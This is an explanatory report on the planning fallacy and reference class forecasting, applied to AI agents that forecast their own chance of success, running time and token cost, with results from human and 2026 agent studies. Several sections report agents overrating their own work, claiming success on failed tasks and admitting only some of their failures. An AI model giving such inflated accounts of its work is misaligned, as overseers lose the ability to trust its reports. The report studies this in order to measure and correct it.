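# Reference class forecasting as a check on optimistic plans from AI agents

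## What are the planning fallacy, the outside view and a learned critic?

Reference class forecasting predicts how a plan will turn out from the record of similar plans, whereas most planners work from the details of the plan itself. It grew out of psychological research in the 1970s on why people expect their own projects to go better than similar projects usually do, and governments later adopted a version of it for budgeting public works. AI systems now write plans and forecast their outcomes too, which raises the question of whether their forecasts are also too optimistic.

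Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer who wants an AI coding agent to repair an error in an authentication service. The engineer first asks how likely the repair is to succeed and is told 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message identifies the problem. Partway through the work, another agent reviews the progress and estimates 78%. A third agent reads the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimates 92%. The engineer, now suspicious, brings in one more agent with instructions to be adversarial, and it still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

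A single wrong forecast is weak evidence of overoptimism, because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 92% will still be wrong about one time in twelve. To find out whether agents are too optimistic, we have to compare many forecasts with their outcomes, and it helps to know what the forecaster could have known beforehand.

In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. A run, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. A plan is the course of action the agent sets down, often with a forecast of its chance of success, duration or cost. A learned critic is a model trained to score a plan or a partial run by how likely it is to succeed. Some critics judge only the final result, and others give a score after each step. By contrast, all four opinions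 about the authentication patch came from models that were only prompted for an opinion.

### Where the idea came from

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that they published as a paper in 1979. They distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how novels sell. They argued that people rely on what they know about the case even when they know little, and that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take despite years of missing their own schedules.

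A forecast takes the inside view if it is based on the details of the plan, and the outside view if it is based on how similar cases turned out. (The 1977 text uses the earlier terms "internal approach" and "external approach".) The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome, such as success, is the base rate. The planning fallacy is the habit of forecasting that one's own task will go better than similar past tasks did, despite knowing how those went.

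The inside view can produce optimistic estimates even without wishful thinking. A building opens on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose ten such problems could each cause a delay, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a planner who correctly considers each one unlikely still faces a 40% chance of delay. According to Kahneman and Tversky, padding the estimate seldom fixes this because the padded figure stays too close to the original. A planner taking the outside view instead bases the estimate on how long similar projects usually take, which doesn't require predicting how the plan might fail.

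The best-known illustration is a story Kahneman tells at his own expense in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft of the textbook would take. The estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average compared with the others.

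Fox knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was similar to the others. He had not connected the history of other teams with the future of his own until he was asked. After hearing his answer, the team debated for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman writes that the accuracy of the outside view here was a fluke and should not count as evidence for the method. A well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which one then adjusts for whatever is special about the case.

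The 1979 paper gives a formula for how far to move an intuitive estimate toward the average. The forecaster picks a reference class, looks up or estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate, and then judges how predictable such outcomes are. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but books of its kind average 4,000. To judge predictability, the forecaster can ask how often the publisher, shown two manuscripts, could tell which would sell more. If the answer is 80% of the time, doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, on an index that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight. The adjusted forecast is the average plus that fraction of the gap between the average and the intuitive estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no ability to rank manuscripts should forecast 4,000 for every book of this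 kind, however impressive one seems. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Today, "reference class forecasting" usually means the version governments use for public projects, which corrects a plan's estimate using the distribution of outcomes in a reference class.

### Students and their deadlines

The evidence that people underestimate how long ordinary tasks will take comes largely from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who ran five studies with university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students in the final term of an honors thesis and asked when each would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the real dates. The 33 who finished while the records ran had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate. The students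 also predicted when they would submit if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and just under half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

Although the students misjudged how long their theses would take, they predicted fairly well which ones would take longer than others. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

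In a later study, students were 74% certain, on average, that they would finish a school project by the date they named, but they finished 37% of the projects by then. Another group thought aloud while forecasting. Buehler and colleagues classified 71% of their thoughts as plans for the work, 7% as about past experience, and 3% as about things that might go wrong this time.

The fourth study tested whether forecasts could be made more accurate. 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. One group forecast without any prompting. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group described that record and then linked it to the new task by working out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual, and writing a plausible story in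 which that happened. In the fifth study, 123 other students acted as observers. Each saw the prediction of someone from the unprompted group, along with that person's plans, past record or both, and then forecast when that person would finish.

| Who forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, either way | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
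| Students who recalled past tasks | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who linked past tasks to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling past assignments had almost no effect on students' forecasts by itself. Linking those memories to the task removed the optimistic bias, and later writers cite this result in favor of the outside view. But the average error did not shrink. Forecasts that had been too short overall became too long about as often as too short, which helps in budgeting for a hundred students but not in predicting when a particular student will finish. Buehler and colleagues also concede that the design leaves the cause open, since the linking exercise made students imagine a less rosy future, and that alone might have made their forecasts less optimistic. Past experience was also a poor guide in this study. The students remembered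 finishing assignments about a day before the deadline but completed the tutorial well ahead of its deadline, so a forecast copied directly from the past would have been far too pessimistic.

Observers were much more likely than the people doing the task to mention the doer's history (48% against 2%). Their predictions were less optimistic but no more accurate, because they overestimated the completion time by 1.7 days, while the doers underestimated it by 1.3.

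This contrast between doer and observer is the shakiest of the findings. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, identify five earlier studies that bear on it. In two, the people doing the task were more optimistic than the observers. The other three found no difference in bias, and in one of those, on a software project, the people who were going to do the work forecast it more accurately than outsiders did. Roy and colleagues then randomly assigned one student in each pair to count sheets of paper or look for spelling errors while the other watched. Both members of a pair tended to underestimate the counting and overestimate the spell-check, so involvement in the task seemed not to matter. The tasks took only a few minutes and little was at stake, which may be why the result differs from that of the tutorial study. As with the spell-check,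 people overestimate some tasks, especially very short or unfamiliar ones.

### What to look for in an agent

Whether we should expect the planning fallacy in AI agents depends partly on why people commit it. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) proposes that people underestimate the work remaining because doing so makes the present more pleasant. Their workload is then spread less well over time, but up to a point the benefit outweighs the harm. The model fits experiments in which the bias grew when people were rewarded for speed and shrank when they were rewarded for accurate forecasts. This explanation gives no obvious reason for a language model to be optimistic. The older explanation is that focusing on the case at hand leads people to neglect the record of similar past cases. That doesn't depend on feelings, so it could apply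 to anything that forecasts by reading its own plan.

One case in Kaddour and colleagues seems to fit this pattern. The task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. An agent that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was that it could not confirm the exact name of a setting without an outside reference. An agent that had seen the finished patch estimated 82%, because the logic seemed sound. The patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on a patch's surface when it looks plausible. This is a single example, which they chose because it illustrates the point.

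We can test agents for three signs of the planning fallacy found in the human studies: being optimistic about outcomes, ignoring a known track record, and being more optimistic about their own work than about others'.

Optimism is the easiest to establish. An agent is optimistic if, over many runs, its average forecast is higher than its success rate. This isn't enough to show the planning fallacy, because a forecaster who has never seen how similar tasks ended may be too hopeful out of ignorance. Fox, however, knew how similar tasks had ended. To show that an agent neglects the record of similar tasks, an experimenter has to give it that record, make sure the record is relevant, and check whether the forecast changes as much as it should.

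Testing whether an agent favors its own work requires a comparison in which only the ownership changes, for instance the same patch with and without a note that the agent wrote it. "Own" could mean work from the same run or work by another copy of the same model. The authentication patch fits the second sense, because the agents that judged it were separate agents built on the model that wrote it. The human evidence for this mark is divided, so an agent that didn't show it could still resemble human planners on the other two marks.

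### Calibration and discrimination

The thesis students got the level of their forecasts wrong but the order largely right. For forecasts of success or failure, getting the level right is called calibration, and getting the order right is called discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks given an 80% forecast should succeed. They discriminate well when the tasks that succeed were given higher probabilities than the tasks that fail.

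An agent might forecast its chances of success on five tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and then get outcomes of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 is success and 0 is failure.

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate. The forecasts average 0.76 and two tasks in five succeeded, so overconfidence is 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.64, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.308. Calibration and discrimination both affect the score, so a poor score could be due to either or both.

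AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. The success at 0.9 had a higher forecast than all three failures, and the success at 0.8 had a higher forecast than two and tied with the third. The AUROC is therefore 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The publisher who could order 80% of manuscript pairs was estimating much the same quantity.

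Researchers often also report the expected calibration error. They group forecasts with similar probabilities, measure the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Now replace the agent with a rule that knows only the base rate and answers 0.4 every time.

| Forecasts for the five tasks | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
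|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.308 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| The agent's forecasts, each lowered by 0.36 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.92 |

The constant forecast has the better Brier score and no overconfidence, but it is useless for decisions about a particular task because it gives every task the same 0.4. Someone with time to check two of the five results by hand could use the agent's inflated forecasts to pick the tasks at 0.6 and 0.7, and would catch two failures. With the constant forecast, they would have to pick at random.

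The last row takes the level from the base rate and the order from the agent, and it has a better Brier score than either alone. This slightly overstates how well the method works, because the correction uses the success rate of these same five tasks, which nobody has in advance. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast doesn't change their order, and neither does pulling them all toward one class average, as the publisher did. A single base rate can therefore correct the level of forecasts but can't rank them. Base rates help with the ranking only when the tasks belong to classes with different success rates. For example, if an agent has fixed 60% of the bugs confined to one file and 10% of those spread over many, those rates rank the single-file bugs higher without using the agent's own forecasts.

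## Do agents overestimate their chance of success?

On hard coding tasks, agents built on the leading models of early 2026 greatly overestimated their chance of success. Results for models released later that year are more mixed. Several were still very overconfident, but Claude Opus 5 underrated its own work in one test, and agents writing computer-checkable proofs almost always correctly judged whether they had succeeded.

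### Before and after the work

The early figures come from Kaddour and colleagues, who also reported the failed authentication patch. They randomly drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them. A separate agent built on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed.

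Before the work began, the forecaster had the task description and could read the project's files, but it could not run or change any code. After the work, it also had the finished patch, but no test results. Because the same model made both forecasts, a difference between them reflects the information it had rather than its capability.

| Model and success rate | Forecast made | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score if every forecast were the success rate |
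|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| | after | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| | after | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | after | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Every average in the table is more than 30 points too high. Seeing the patch raised GPT's average slightly and lowered the other two, so the steadily rising confidence in the authentication story was not typical. Across all models and conditions, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

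GPT's row illustrates the arithmetic behind the last column. If 35% of tasks succeed, a forecaster who says 73% every time gets a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.27² + 0.65 × 0.73² = 0.372. Saying 35% every time gives 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.228. GPT's actual forecasts after the work scored 0.40, which is worse than repeating 73%. The forecasts varied from patch to patch, but they tracked the outcomes so loosely that the variation added more error than it removed.

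An agent's overall level of confidence is fairly easy to correct once outcomes are known. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the forecasts GPT made after finishing the work to fit the outcomes, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaled forecasts were still just as weak at ranking successes above failures.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. One reason may be the anchoring that Kaddour and colleagues suspected in the dark-mode case, since a forecaster without a patch to anchor on has to think about how hard the task is. A model may also have already removed the mistakes it can spot while writing the patch, so a second copy of it will tend to miss the rest.

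However, the difference may not be real. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant by itself. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, but this is only weak support, since three coin tosses all match one time in four.

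When the two forecasts were combined, better ranking did not bring better calibration. Taking the higher forecast for each task gave the best ranking for GPT and Claude (AUROC 0.68 and 0.65) but increased their overconfidence to 44 and 46 points. Taking the lower one reduced overconfidence to 29 and 26 points, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.54. Consulting several models helped little. Before starting work, all three models gave forecasts on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

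### Doubt partway through

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when a run had used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. If forecasts fell mainly in runs that were going to fail, a user could save money by stopping those runs early.

Average forecasts fell from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 80% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude. Claude's final average was too low, since 27% of its runs succeeded. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell in successful and failed runs alike, and the average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts dropped slightly more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38), so a larger drop did not signal a higher risk of failure.

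By the 75% mark, Claude was no longer overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but it had only 22 successes, so the rise could easily be noise.

### Judging another model's patch

One explanation for the overconfidence is that models favor their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches as well as their own.

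| Judge | Average forecast for GPT's patches | Average forecast for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. GPT may have favored its own work, but its patches may also have been better, since it succeeded more often than Gemini on the full set of 100 tasks (35% against 22%). The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the two models' patches differed in content as well as author.

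Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause. Human planners are often said to be more realistic about other people's projects than about their own, but these models showed no sign of that.

### Do newer models forecast better?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a longer series of models, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The instructions warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chance of success.

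Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and ranking seemed to improve too, but most of them ranked problems less well than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend with ability in either overconfidence or ranking.

The third experiment used longer work. Ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, tackled 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. Each could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each one. A final forecast came after it had submitted its solution. (A second experiment, in which models saw their own earlier failures, bears on whether a track record corrects them.)

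Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Four of the ten, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting than after the first call. The Sonnet models' ranking improved at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Several of these models' rankings recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted solution. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

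Claude's confidence rose during the work in Barkan's experiment but fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different Claude models, tasks and questions. In Barkan's experiment, the agent doing the work gave an estimate after every call, with a reminder that 70 calls were more than it needed. Kaddour and colleagues asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Any of these differences could have contributed, and neither study can separate their effects.

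*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports self-scores collected from newer models in the summer of 2026. The paper mainly studies whether agents can judge their own running time, but it also includes agents' ratings of their finished work on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests measure how much of the program's behavior it has reproduced. A self-score is therefore a guess at a percentage, not a probability of success.

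Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. Their self-scores were often near 80 and had little correlation with their real scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

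Opus 5 may seem modest only because it did so well on these tasks. Its average score was 96.8%, against 82.0% for Sol, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. Both models guessed around 70% for rebuilding the PHP interpreter but scored 7% and 14.5%, so Opus 5 could overrate a failure as badly as Sol did. Finding out whether Opus 5 is less optimistic would require giving it tasks that it mostly fails.

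### Models of late 2026

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could judge whether finished code was correct. They collected 1,090 wrong solutions to programming requests and paired each with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then accepted or rejected all 2,180 solutions without being told which model had written them. Their judgments were right 53% of the time, and the best model's about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

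The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they mostly replaced overconfidence with the opposite error, rejecting between 41% and 58% of the correct solutions.

This was a hard test, because every mistake the reviewers had to catch was one that an agent had already missed before submitting its work as finished. In everyday use most submissions may be fine, since agents on the same benchmark completed 95% of requests when they got them one at a time. If we read each submission as a forecast of certain success, those agents were overconfident by only five points, because they made few mistakes even though they had little ability to spot them. The same habit of declaring success would be far more overconfident on SWE-bench Pro, where the early-2026 models failed about two-thirds of the time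 or more.

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller open model, Qwen-3.8 27B, to read records of complete runs by three other models and estimate the probability that each run had succeeded.

| Type of task | Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: calibration error | GPT-5.6 Sol: AUROC | Qwen-3.8 27B: calibration error | Qwen-3.8 27B: AUROC |
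|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 73% | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Business workflows | 39% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Long tasks using supplied skills | 49% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Calibration was much worse on the two harder sets, as we would expect from forecasters that give high estimates whatever the task. Sol could not rank the business workflows by likelihood of success, and the smaller model ranked tasks better than Sol on all three sets. Like Kaddour's cross-judging, these forecasts show overconfidence about other models' work.

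Some newer models did better when answering questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, compared agents' stated confidence with their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence, and 89% of its answers were right. Fable 5's confidence was also some help in choosing which answers to check, since 95% of those it put at 90% or above were correct, compared with 65% of those it put in the 80s. Sol's confidence was little help because it put every answer at 90% or above.

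Agents can also judge their own success much more accurately when the work itself provides good evidence of it. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a simulated two-armed robot, with camera images and sensor readings. The agents then reported whether they had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result. GPT-6 Astra reported success 57 times and was right 54 times. It admitted 14 of its 20 failures. Across two software setups, Opus 5 was right in 66 of its 90 reports of success, and it admitted only 37% of its failures in one setup and 29% in the other. Many of the other failed attempts hit a limit on time or tool calls before the agent made any report, so they don't all count as false claims. The two models wrongly reported failure only twice in total.

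*AutoformBench* (2026) provides the clearest contrast with ordinary code. Its agents write mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, 2,959 of 2,969 final reports agreed with the grader, and the other ten falsely claimed success. This accuracy probably comes from Lean either accepting or rejecting each proof, which leaves an agent much less to guess. Coding agents can also run tests, but they often write the tests themselves, and Cuadron and Gupta found that passing self-written tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake.

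### How much depends on the question

Several researchers have tried to improve forecasts by changing how they ask for them, with limited success. Every model in Barkan's first experiment was overconfident despite a warning about costly mistakes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence, and all three produced estimates above the success rate. Kaddour and colleagues had more effect by telling the reviewer to look for bugs, but forecasts were still at least 20 points too high.

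Information about how the work will be judged may matter more than phrasing. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their scores on long, specialized tasks on average, but their errors were much smaller and less scattered when they knew more about the protocol.

King and colleagues found that telling the model to consider the separate conditions for success barely changed its answers. They then had it list those conditions, estimate the chance of each one in a separate call, and multiply the results. With Qwen, the calibration error on business workflows fell from 0.49 to 0.13. As with the ten possible delays to the building, multiplying lowers forecasts whether or not the model has identified a real problem, so better calibration was to be expected. Qwen's ranking hardly changed on two of the three sets and got worse on software repairs. Sol's ranking improved on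 all three, from 0.50 to 0.67 on the business workflows, so for that model the procedure seems to have brought out something missing from its direct answers.

The effect of when agents are asked to score themselves is harder to assess, because few studies change the timing while keeping everything else fixed. *AgentTime* also varied the models and the wording. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 received the request with the task, which was worded as an estimate "from your own sense of effort" and could be read as asking how hard the agent had tried. Opus 5 and Sol were asked "How well did you do?" in a new message after finishing. A question that arrives afterwards might lower the score by suggesting that something is wrong, but Sol still overrated itself when asked that way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that their design can't isolate the effect of timing.

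A model can be too generous on one test and too harsh on another. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own programs, while Opus 5 underrated its own. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the same two models to accept or reject anonymous code, Sol rejected about half of the correct solutions and Opus 5 accepted most of the wrong ones. Subtracting 20 points from Sol's forecasts because it overrated itself on one benchmark could therefore make them less accurate on another. Any correction has to be based on outcomes from similar tasks, with the question asked in the same way.

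## Do agents underestimate the time and cost of a task?

Agents usually overestimate how long a task will take but underestimate how many tokens it will use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Providers mostly charge by the token, so an agent that underestimates its tokens also underestimates its cost. Agents are optimistic about tokens in the way that human planners, such as the thesis students, tend to be optimistic about time.

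### Clock time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 short tasks, including summaries, logic puzzles, stories and programs ranging from "hello world" to a regular-expression engine. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need, then did the task while a timer ran. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too long.

| Model | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Correlation between forecast and actual time |
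|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 (not significant) |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o often forecast minutes for work that took seconds. The two small open models usually guessed too low, and their guesses had no reliable relation to the actual times. OLMo3-7B forecast about 1.8 times the actual duration on easy tasks but 0.4 times on the hardest ones, which would happen if its guesses varied much less across tasks than the durations did.

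The size of the error depends partly on how long the model takes. GPT-5's median ratio of forecast to actual time was 7.8 at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra reasoning, which slowed the work and so brought the actual time closer to the forecast. Qwen3-8B has an optional thinking mode that makes it write three to five times as many tokens. With thinking on, its forecasts ranked the tasks better (a correlation of 0.44) but were further below the actual times, with a median ratio of 0.59, because they did not allow for the time spent thinking.

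Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs, many of which differed in length by a factor of two to four. The next test used 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labeled as more difficult finished sooner. In one of these, a "hard" coding task took 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in 2 of the 11. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four guessing models would is about 12% (treating their answers as independent). GPT-5 was probably judging by apparent difficulty, which works for most pairs but not for those selected to defeat it, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 ranks ordinary tasks.

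Six further tasks required an agent with tools, such as building a landing page or debugging a project with several files. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o succeeded on only two. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and for three of those it had forecast only 0.4 to 0.8 of the actual time. An agent can therefore greatly overestimate the time for a run that goes smoothly and still underestimate it for one that gets stuck.

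Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on 222 longer and more varied tasks from 18 benchmarks. Each agent forecast its time in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Share of forecasts too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual | Typical miss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
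| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The last two columns are geometric means, which suit errors measured as ratios. If one forecast is double the actual time and another is half of it, the average ratio is 1 because the errors cancel, but the typical miss is a factor of 2. Fable 5.1's forecasts were 30% too high on average, but a single forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 2.6.

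The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, so Sol's larger overestimate seems to come mostly from finishing sooner. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove the average bias, but a typical forecast would still be off by a factor of about 2.5. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly fits Sol's figures in the table.

The agents forecast longer times for longer tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of forecast and actual time, where a slope of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to actual times and a slope of 0 means that they don't grow at all. The slope was 0.89 for both Sol and Fable 5.1, and 1.12 for Astra. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's forecast was on average about eight times as long, so Sol overestimated longer tasks by a slightly smaller factor. Astra overestimated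 them by a slightly larger factor, although the interval for its slope (0.97 to 1.29) includes 1.

Older models did much worse at this on ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both guessed close to 90 minutes for most programs, and the slopes were only 0.19 and 0.24. Opus 4.8's forecasts were closer largely by luck, because it happened to work for about as long as it usually guessed. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes against an actual 85, and 64% were within a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.5's averaged 72 minutes against an actual 17.5, and 1% were that close. On its runs of under 25 minutes, Opus 4.8 overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

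The newer models may be better at ranking tasks by length, but the 222 tasks were also easier to rank because they mix exam questions with large projects, whereas the ProgramBench tasks all resemble one another. Letting Opus 5 and Sol read a program's documentation, or explore the program with tools, did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

### Tokens

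Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded the token use of eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per task. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In separate sessions, the same agents forecast how many tokens they would read (input) and write (output) at each stage of a task. They could first explore the project and run its tests, but not repair anything. Their instructions included a worked example in which an agent estimated 1.27 million tokens for a bug that affected many files.

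All eight models underestimated their token use on most tasks. The shortfall was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. The forecasts also only weakly distinguished tasks that used many tokens from tasks that used few. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means its forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

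The worked example might have biased the forecasts, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Most of the other models did not reliably produce an estimate without an example. The underestimates became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had apparently been raising the forecasts toward realistic figures.

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to estimate a task's cost as to do the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens for the estimate as for the task, and its estimates correlated with actual costs only slightly less than the best model's did.

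Some of the error was unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. The most expensive of the four runs used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Bai and colleagues averaged token use over the four runs, which removes part of this variation. The variation therefore probably doesn't account for all of the weak correlation, and it doesn't by itself explain why most forecasts were too low.

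The forecasts may have missed repeated work, which a forecast leaves out if it is based on a plan that works the first time. In runs that used many tokens, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and they were no more likely to succeed than in runs that used a moderate number. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

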